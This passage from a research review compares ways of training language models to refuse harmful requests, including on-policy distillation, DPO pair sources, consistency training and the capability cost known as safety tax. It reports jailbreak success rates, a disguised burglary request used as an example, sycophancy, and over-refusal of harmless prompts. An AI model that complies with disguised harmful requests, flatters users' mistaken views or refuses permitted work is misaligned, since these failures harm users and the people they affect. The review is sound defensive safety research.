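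This is good evidence that the source of the prefixes can affect how long safety lasts, even when ordinary tests show no difference. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the prefixes, because the on-policy student used KL(student‖teacher) and the off-policy student used KL(teacher‖student). The off-policy text also came from another model, so that student faced both the style mismatch and the prefix mismatch.

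Whether fresh answers helped depended on the teacher. When Shang and colleagues used a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining, the on-policy student's attack success rate rose to 15.82% after fine-tuning, compared with 14.16% for a student with ordinary safety training and no distillation.

### When the teacher's corrections stop helping

A teacher that reads a long harmful answer may continue it, even when instructed to refuse. Liu and colleagues measured this with the teacher rescue rate, the share of unfinished student answers that the instructed teacher can bring to a safe end. This rate fell sharply as the unfinished answers grew longer. Their method, EOPSA, therefore limits the length of the student's answers during training. It checks the rescue rate every 50 updates at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and uses the longest length at which the rate is at least 75%. On Qwen3-1.7B,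 the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at the first check, because the beginnings of the student's answers had become safer.

EOPSA also discards most of the teacher's corrections. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and teacher, but more than half of the divergence at those tokens was unrelated to safety. For example, the teacher might prefer "handle" to "approach". EOPSA keeps only safety-related corrections, such as a change from "Then" to "But", or from planning the task to checking the user's intention. It identifies them with word lists that a language model prepares before training. This leaves only 1% to 2% of tokens, or about seven per answer on Qwen3-1.7B.

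The next table compares the methods in tests by Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, then over-refusal, then reasoning, in percent:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
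| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

OPSA was again safer than ThinkSafe, but this time it refused more harmless requests on all three models and reasoned slightly worse on two. Liu and colleagues ran each method with its developers' settings, including LoRA for ThinkSafe. These results therefore support OPSA's advantage in safety much more strongly than its advantage in reasoning.

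Of EOPSA's two changes, selecting tokens improved safety more than limiting the rollouts. On Qwen3-1.7B, plain on-policy self-distillation gave 83.5% safe answers. Limiting the rollouts raised this to 86.1%, while selecting tokens raised it to 89.2%. Part of the benefit of on-policy training therefore depends on leaving out many of the changes the teacher would make.

Updating the teacher along with the student made the model safer but worse at reasoning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 updates, without EOPSA's two changes, safe answers rose from 83.5% to 91.6% and the reasoning average fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

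Even a frozen teacher can pass on unwanted behaviour. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher written safety principles and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text. Its safety on one benchmark rose from 69% to 99%, but its answers became short and formulaic. It won 25% of paired comparisons with the original model on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change. The principles had already made the teacher terse and cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that KL(student‖teacher) amplified this by heavily penalising anything the teacher was unlikely to write.

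In the same experiment, GRPO kept helpfulness at 51% and achieved a similar win rate for safety (64% compared with 65%), but its score for complying with safe requests on another benchmark fell from 95% to 52%. As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose fine-tuning the teacher on a fixed mixture of cautious and fuller answers before distilling on-policy.

### Correcting only a few words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by changing the model's internal activations instead of giving it a written instruction. The method compares activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then adds that direction to the activations at every token. In the paper's safety tests, this teacher gave harmful answers to at most 0.07% of requests, compared with 0.7% to 4.5% for teachers with a written instruction. But it also refuses harmless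 requests, so a student that copied all its behaviour would be useless.

SafeSteer needs only 100 harmful prompts, with eight rollouts each, and no general training data. It applies the KL loss to only 50 tokens, chosen because steering consistently makes them more likely. Across seven tests, the average attack success rate fell from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. It fell much less on two Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. General ability changed by less than one point on all four models.

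These models were already fairly safe, and the method assumes a model that can already refuse. The results also leave out over-refusal, which matters when the teacher refuses everything. A poor choice of words can also make the model much less safe. When Li and colleagues selected words from the ordinary Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered teacher's, the list filled up with paragraph breaks. The trained model learned to insert blank lines, and its attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

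SafeSteer shows that on-policy training can work with very few newly generated answers. It can't show that new answers are necessary, because it has no version trained on fixed answers for comparison.

### What the fresh answers cost

On-policy training is slow because the model has to write each answer one token at a time before it can learn from it, and the teacher then has to process the same answer. Three passes over OPSA's 40,000 prompts require 120,000 new answers. ThinkSafe generates one answer per prompt and reuses it, which is why on-policy self-distillation took about twelve times as long as ThinkSafe when Lee and colleagues compared them.

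Much of this generation appears to be unnecessary. EOPSA spent 94% less time on rollouts than OPSA, mostly because it used only 6,400 of them, about 5% as many. Compared with plain on-policy self-distillation on the same amount of data, it cut rollout time by 49% and training time by 28%. Training on only 1% to 2% of the tokens does not reduce computation by the same proportion, because the model still has to generate the rest.

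Rollouts can also be very short. Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of safe answers from 54.4% to 80.3% using a fixed limit of 32 tokens and no token selection. The adaptive limit reached 86.1% but took about 50% longer. This fits the finding that most corrections fall near the start of an answer.

The case for using the extra compute is strongest for small models. OPSA improved on ThinkSafe's safety score by 8.9 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.5 on Qwen3-0.6B, where rollouts take little compute, but by only 0.3 on Qwen3-8B, where they take more and the fixed dataset had already worked well. A developer might also get much of the benefit by generating a new dataset once per pass, though none of these safety studies tried it. In a document-retrieval experiment by Qiu and colleagues, this was enough to improve on fixed errors.

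## Do a model's own answers teach refusal better than those of people or stronger models?

Training with ThinkSafe usually made models safer than training on datasets written by stronger models, such as SafeChain, but the datasets also differed in size and filtering. In cleaner tests, which keep the prompts fixed and change who writes the answers, self-generated answers often but not always do best. The largest gaps appear in preference training when an outside source writes every good answer and the model in training writes every bad one. These gaps are weak evidence that the model's own words help, because such pairs have other problems.

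### How DPO learns from a pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref, and minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant, often 0.1. The expression in square brackets measures how much more log-probability the preferred answer has gained than the rejected one. It is 0 at the start of training, which gives a loss of 0.69.

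Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and training makes each token of the preferred answer about 16% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 14% less probable. Each change is 0.15 nats per token, so the bracket reaches 30 and the loss falls to 0.05. The factor that scales the updates also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.05. A slight change of style throughout the answer can therefore make the loss small, after which further training on the pair has little effect.

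### Seven sources of pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. All six had already been through supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data. The 10,000 prompts came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and stayed the same while the source of the answers changed. For the test, GPT-4o scored each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the ASR in percent:

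| Source of pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Pool of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of the six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o preferred, own rejected | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
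| Larger model preferred, own rejected | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer, own rejected | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Pairs made only from the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models, although on Qwen2-7B the lead over the best alternative was three requests out of 100. The model's own answers also did better in an experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset.

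The source of the answers mattered much less for general ability. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 general prompts and tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. For each model, the average scores from different sources stayed within two percentage points of each other, though scores on individual benchmarks sometimes differed more. Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers, compared with 47% after training on the original dataset, but a higher score on TruthfulQA made up the difference. These models did not train on the safety pairs, so the result does not show how much general ability a model loses by training on them.

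### Why a stronger model's answers did worse

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how easily the preferred and rejected answers can be told apart. When GPT-4o writes every preferred answer and a small model writes every rejected one, the small model can learn to recognize which model wrote an answer without learning what makes an answer safe. The training loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on pairs written entirely by the small model fell slowly. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped when the small model had written both.

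Across models and sources, the ASR was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar pairs may give a safety signal that is too weak or inconsistent.

They also looked for the feature that let the model distinguish its own answers from SafeRLHF's preferred answers, using pairs containing one of each. The attack success rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched how closely the answers addressed the prompt. If the model was using a stylistic shortcut, none of these three features alone explains it.

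The way the pairs were labelled may also explain the results. In the three worst sources, answers were labelled better or worse solely by who wrote them. In the other four, a reward model or human annotators judged the answers. Since the models had already had some safety training, some of their own answers were probably refusals. A rule that always rejects the model's answer would then train it against its own refusals, and changing length, formatting or relevance would not fix this. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model labels the pairs from GPT-4o and the larger models. Those versions would help to test this explanation, but the table of safety results does not include them.

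In SafeRLHF's original pairs, both answers came from outside models, mostly related to one another, and annotators judged them. These pairs gave a mean ASR of 26%, less than half that of the pairs labelled by author. Outside answers can therefore work much better when both answers in a pair come from similar sources. The remaining evidence that a model's own answers work better is the smaller gap between their 14% and the 22% to 28% from the other judged sources.

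That gap depends on the grader. Wang and colleagues also used a keyword test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer lacks a stock refusal phrase. On this test, the mean ASR was 54% for the model's own pairs and 36% for the pool of 11 models, and the pool did at least as well on every model. The keyword test probably misses many refusals in unfamiliar words. After training on its own answers, Mistral-7B v0.3 had an ASR of 68% by keywords but only 3% as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average harmfulness scores were also lower with the model's own pairs for all six models. One judge and 100 requests are too few to settle small differences. The study also didn't test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

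### When a model's own answers are too alike

Training a model on pairs of its own answers can also make it less safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes an experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the unsafe prompts in the training set. Each model generated two answers per prompt. A judge preferred refusals to other answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to make them refuse.

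For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other, so it can fall even while both become less probable. The lost probability moves to other answers, and here much of it went to harmful ones. The researchers call this likelihood displacement. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes".

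They predict which pairs will cause the problem from the model's internal representations. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The similarity score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that training to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one is likely to lower both. The researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only 5% of Llama's pairs, all with low scores, which prevented the loss of refusals. This fits the idea that pairs can be too alike as well as too different. It also means that a model that is already fairly safe should not be trained on just any two of its own answers.

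Selecting answer pairs more carefully can reduce harmful answers even when the same model writes them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of three models and chose pairs using separate scores for helpfulness and harm. They compared these with existing SafeRLHF pairs, which Alpaca-7B had written. For Alpaca-7B, which had therefore written both sets, the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench was 66.3% with the existing pairs and 58.1% with the new ones. For Vicuna-7B, which had not written the existing pairs, the rate fell from 7.6% to 3.5%. The third model gave almost no harmful answers with either set.

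### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request may comply when a user disguises it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the good answer to the plain request as training data for the disguised one. They call this consistency training because it teaches the model to behave the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. The method also applies to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, where the cue is the opinion itself.

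The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the text of the answer. Suppose a model refuses the burglary request when asked directly but complies when the user claims to be writing a novel. BCT works as follows:

1. The initial model answers the plain request, and the software stores the refusal.
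2. The software pairs that refusal with the novelist's version of the request.
3. Ordinary SFT trains the model to give the stored refusal to the disguised request.

BCT resembles refusal steering in reverse, because it obtains a refusal to the undisguised prompt and then adds the disguise. As in ThinkSafe, the data are self-generated but not strictly on-policy.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses no answer text. It trains the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to match the initial model's activations on the plain one. The loss is the average of

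‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

over layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the initial model. Before using this loss, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help at all. They copied activations from plain questions into Gemma 2 2B while it processed sycophantic ones, and the share of cases in which it avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

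ACT and BCT worked about equally well against sycophancy. ACT was less effective against jailbreaks, but it caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 52.2%, while BCT reduced it to 2.9%.

Consistency training depends on the model behaving well on the plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, and they warn that unfiltered data could make a model consistently unsafe. Gautam, Shah and colleagues later extended the method to other failures in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) and found that the best version depended on the failure. BCT almost eliminated signs of distress after a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, while all three methods that match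 internal states made those signs worse.

### Fresh answers against stale ones

Irpan and colleagues describe two ways that training answers can become stale. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes the rules for good answers but keeps a dataset that follows the old rules. Capability staleness occurs when the answers come from an older, weaker model, and copying them lowers the new model's quality. Generating new answers avoids specification staleness only if the model already follows the new rules on plain prompts. The paper's BCT experiments tested capability staleness.

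For sycophancy, the stale answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Four of the five models avoided sycophancy 6.5 to 10 percentage points more often after training on fresh answers than after training on stale ones, and Gemma 2 2B did equally well with both. Training on stale answers could also damage general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% on MMLU before training, 66.4% after training on stale answers and 89.1% after training on fresh ones.

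For jailbreaks, the stale answers came from the previous generation of the same model family: Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before training, after training on stale answers, and after training on fresh answers:

| Model | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
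|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 3.9 / 33.7 | 51.4 / 18.7 / 20.3 | 89.5 / 83.7 / 86.0 | 98.1 / 81.9 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 6.1 / 11.0 | 55.5 / 17.4 / 18.4 | 93.0 / 83.3 / 93.0 | 97.1 / 69.9 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 11.2 / 2.9 | 47.2 / 13.9 / 8.4 | 89.5 / 82.6 / 77.9 | 98.1 / 87.5 / 73.1 |

Neither source did better on both safety and helpfulness. On both Gemma models, stale answers led to fewer successful attacks but more refusals of harmless requests, while on Gemini fresh answers had that effect. The results look more like different trade-offs between safety and helpfulness than evidence that one source teaches refusal better. Irpan and colleagues chose one training run per method by its combined score for the two goals, so a different selection rule could have changed these trade-offs. The over-refusal tests were also small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and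 105 from WildJailbreak.

The jailbreak-trained models' MMLU scores were better evidence of capability staleness. All three models scored higher when trained on fresh answers, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 points.

Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous-generation teacher may not have been old enough to do much harm. But the two experiments differ in more than the teacher's age. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also another company's model, with a different style, and the sycophancy task required factual answers. A weaker teacher can easily get a factual question wrong but may still write an adequate refusal.

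The same experiments also show that training on self-generated pairs doesn't always help. Irpan and colleagues tried DPO, with the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the prompt with the cue as the rejected one. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided sycophancy 73.0% of the time, down from 86.0%.

### The author's wording or a better refusal?

Some human-written refusals may do badly because they are generic. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical test of this choice of author, made while developing a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. In each training pair, the rejected answer was the model's ordinary answer, and the preferred answer was a refusal written either by a person or by the model under instruction. The human refusals had high perplexity under the model.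 Training on them made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals avoided both problems.

Li and colleagues give no figures, and their example suggests a confound, because the model's own answer is also more specific than the human-written one. When the question is how to create a computer virus, the human-written reply is an apology that would fit any question, while the model's reply refers to computer viruses.

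Zhang and colleagues tested specific refusals more directly with SFT. They trained pretrained models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, changing only the answers to the harmful requests. Some answers were fixed refusals. Others came from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, either in its usual style or after an instruction to analyse why the request was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench after safety training, then after further training on 10,000 harmless examples:

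| Answers to harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3 / 74.8 | 23.9 / 86.5 | 41.9 / 79.8 |
| Instruction-tuned version, usual style | 46.5 / 63.8 | 18.3 / 73.2 | 37.7 / 68.7 |
| Instruction-tuned version, with analysis | 28.8 / 58.7 | 10.5 / 70.1 | 35.1 / 60.6 |

Answers with analysis did best throughout, even though essentially the same model also wrote the answers in the usual style. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good refusal should be likely under the original model and tied to the request, and that sampling a refusal from a model ensures neither. Perplexity explains only part of the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on answers with analysis led to outputs with slightly higher perplexity than training on answers in the usual style (2.5 compared with 2.4), but far fewer of those outputs were harmful.

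The closest test of wording alone has the target model rephrase outside answers while keeping their content. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* does this with three safety datasets and s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The average share of safe answers on three tests was 99.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 96.3% after training on the rephrased version. For STAR-1 it was 98.4% and 98.1%, and for R1-ACT it was 98.4% both times. On a fourth test, rephrasing STAR-1 reduced harmful answers from 17.1% to 4.8%, but rephrasing the other two datasets made almost no difference.

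This model could learn to refuse from examples that weren't in its own words. Just ten of the original examples raised its average safety from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset. The more consistent benefit of rephrasing was that the model kept more of its reasoning ability.

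## How much capability and helpfulness does each kind of data cost?

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, make it refuse harmless requests, or both. The source of the training answers affects both problems, but over-refusal seems to depend more on which prompts the data contain.

### The price of a thousand refusals

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "safety tax" after studying s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had made it by training an ordinary chat model on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, either from DirectRefusal or from the harmful part of SafeChain. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully, all in percent:

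| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it also improved safety much less, so the comparison doesn't show that SafeChain can achieve the same safety with a smaller loss of reasoning ability.

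Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models. Training on SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by seven or eight points on two of the three models, but by only one point on the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Since a larger R1-Distill model had written SafeChain's answers, they conjectured that data resembling a model's own output would do less damage. But SafeChain also did little for the 32-billion-parameter model's safety, reducing its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Familiar text may change a model less, which would explain both the small loss of accuracy and the small gain in safety.

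### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a more general explanation. They found that how much a model forgets when it learns a new task τ depends on

E over x from τ of KL(π₀(·|x)‖π(·|x))

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and x is a prompt from the new task. The divergence on the new task predicts losses on old tasks, so a developer can estimate forgetting without testing every earlier ability.

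Shenfeld and colleagues worked this out on a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For a digit, the network only had to name some digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity.

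Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and the odd digits 0.10 in total. Raising each even digit to 0.20 gives perfect accuracy, and the KL divergence from the new distribution to the original is 0.11. Putting all the probability on 0 is equally accurate, but the divergence is 1.71. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens the correct answers the network already gives. SFT on the label 0 pushes the network towards the second.

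The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across these runs, regardless of training method, while measures of change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the closest distribution to the original that was always correct, and used it to generate labels for SFT. The model trained on these labels forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on a fixed dataset can therefore preserve old abilities very well if the answers are close enough to what the model would have said.

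The language-model experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. For at least the first two tasks, the SFT data were answers from stronger models. Dozens of runs with different settings were used to find the best trade-off for each method between accuracy on the new task and performance on six general benchmarks. At the same new-task accuracy, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's benchmark performance than SFT did. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, a strong fit, though looser than in the small network.

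The argument that on-policy training stays close to the original model relies on the same fact about rejection sampling as *ThinkSafe*. Keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 repeatedly moves the model towards its own filtered answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the closest perfect policy available, but neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also concerns KL(π‖π₀), the reverse of the divergence in the forgetting rule, although in the small network the reverse direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

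### Fresh samples or something else in reinforcement learning?

Besides training on the model's own answers, reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that it can penalise bad answers and often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used chemistry questions to test the effect of penalising bad answers. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy preference method that penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT.

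*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the KL penalty on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing it from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare scores within a group as GRPO does, also caused little forgetting. That result is less convincing where REINFORCE learned little, because there was less new learning to interfere with old abilities. On an arithmetic task, for example, it improved the larger Llama model by 7.5 points. GRPO's result is more impressive, because it improved the same model by 60.4 points with no average loss on other tasks.

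Their comparison also included a version of SFT on self-generated data. The initial model answered each prompt five times, and Chen and colleagues kept the correct answers. The table gives the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Model and new task | Teacher's answers | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
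| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The model's own answers did better than the teacher's in only three of the six cases, which weakens the idea that training on text in the model's own style is enough to prevent forgetting. Generating a new dataset before each training pass worked much better, with little or no forgetting in the tests on Qwen models. This method takes far less compute than sampling throughout training, but the safety studies ThinkSafe and OPSA did not test it.

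Chen and colleagues also question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. When the smaller Llama model learned the knowledge task, for instance, training on its own answers produced a smaller divergence than training on the teacher's, but more forgetting. Pooling the tasks may understate the relationship, though, because the small models' divergences after SFT were tens or hundreds of times larger on arithmetic than on knowledge. KL divergence could predict forgetting within each task and still correlate weakly with it when the tasks are combined.

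In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report another challenge to the rule in *RL's Razor*. In their 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more earlier ability than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on prompts from the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so this isn't a direct test of the rule.

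SFT's bad reputation may come partly from how researchers tune it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found SFT highly competitive with on-policy self-distillation when researchers considered old abilities in choosing the settings. Pushing for the last gains on the new task caused severe forgetting with both methods. The teacher matters as well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model.

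Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* trained a model to refuse. *Retaining by Doing* used two safety tests, but only to see whether learning something else weakened existing safety. Learning to refuse may be different, because training has to remove an answer the model strongly prefers. If a model complies with a request 90% of the time and training reduces this to 1%, the divergence KL(π₀‖π) on that request is at least 3.8 nats. Reducing compliance to 0.1% raises the minimum to 5.9 nats. These minimums are the same whoever wrote the refusals. ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B much safer without lowering its reasoning average, so forgetting doesn't simply follow the divergence on harmful requests. The effect on reasoning may depend instead on how much training changes the model's responses to harmless prompts.

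### Refusals in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* comes closest to testing the explanation on refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model rephrased the thoughts and answers in each dataset before training on them. Its reasoning average before safety training was 57.8%, and afterwards it was:

| Safety dataset | Original text | Rephrased text |
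|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Rephrasing helped on all three datasets, but the size of the gains suggests that unfamiliar style causes only part of the capability loss. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step pattern, so putting either into the model's own words also makes the reasoning more varied. STAR-1 already contains full reasoning about each request, and it gained just 3.4 points. If unfamiliar wording alone caused the loss, I would expect STAR-1 to gain more than the other two. Much of the loss more likely occurs because a thousand copies of "I should not answer this question!" teach a model to stop reasoning.

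The model still lost 9 to 16 points when training on the rephrased datasets updated all its weights. When it was trained on rephrased DirectRefusal with a form of LoRA, its share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning score rose slightly to 59.2%. Training on the original text had no effect on safety in the same setting, so this experiment can't show whether it would also preserve reasoning in a setting strong enough to improve safety. Fu and colleagues attribute another part of the reasoning loss to prefixes that the current model would not write, and their on-policy training preserved more reasoning than training on ThinkSafe's fixed answers.

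### Over-refusal without a loss of ability

Training this 7-billion-parameter model on only ten examples made it refuse most harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. Before safety training, it answered every safe prompt in XSTest. After training on ten examples, it answered between 30% and 52% of them, depending on the dataset. With ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful requests, it answered 44%. With all 959 R1-ACT examples, which include harmless requests, it answered 81%.

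*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also found that refusals spread to normal prompts early in fine-tuning, while general ability stayed intact. A developer who checks only mathematics scores would therefore miss the problem. A model kept close to its original behaviour on reasoning tasks may still refuse a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process.

*Safety for Whom?* shows how severe over-refusal can be when all the refusals are the model's own. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. One version refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. Its rate of harmful answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, even though its training prompts were all political. Measuring only harmful answers would therefore have made the training look very successful.

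Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal, and the source of their answers mattered. Replacing SafeChain's answers with Qwen3-8B's own cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Almost all the harmless prompts were the same for both sources of answers.

The two versions differ less than they seem to, because on harmless prompts both trained the model to match the frozen original Qwen3-8B's next-token probabilities instead of copying the stored words. The new answers changed the prefixes on which the model was trained to match them. Unlike SafeChain's answers, the new ones had also passed a check that removed refusals, so some of the benefit may come from checking. The smaller of the two gains is also uncertain because changing the random seed in other runs shifted XSTest over-refusal by up to eight points.

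### Which harmless prompts?

López-Ávila and colleagues also trained on harmless prompts close to the intended boundary, each paired with a harmful prompt on the same subject. For example, the harmless prompt might ask what part a border agency played in a refugee policy, while the harmful one asks for an argument that the agency acted maliciously. Adding the harmless prompts reduced over-refusal on new harmless prompts of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusal of their harmful partners fell modestly, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

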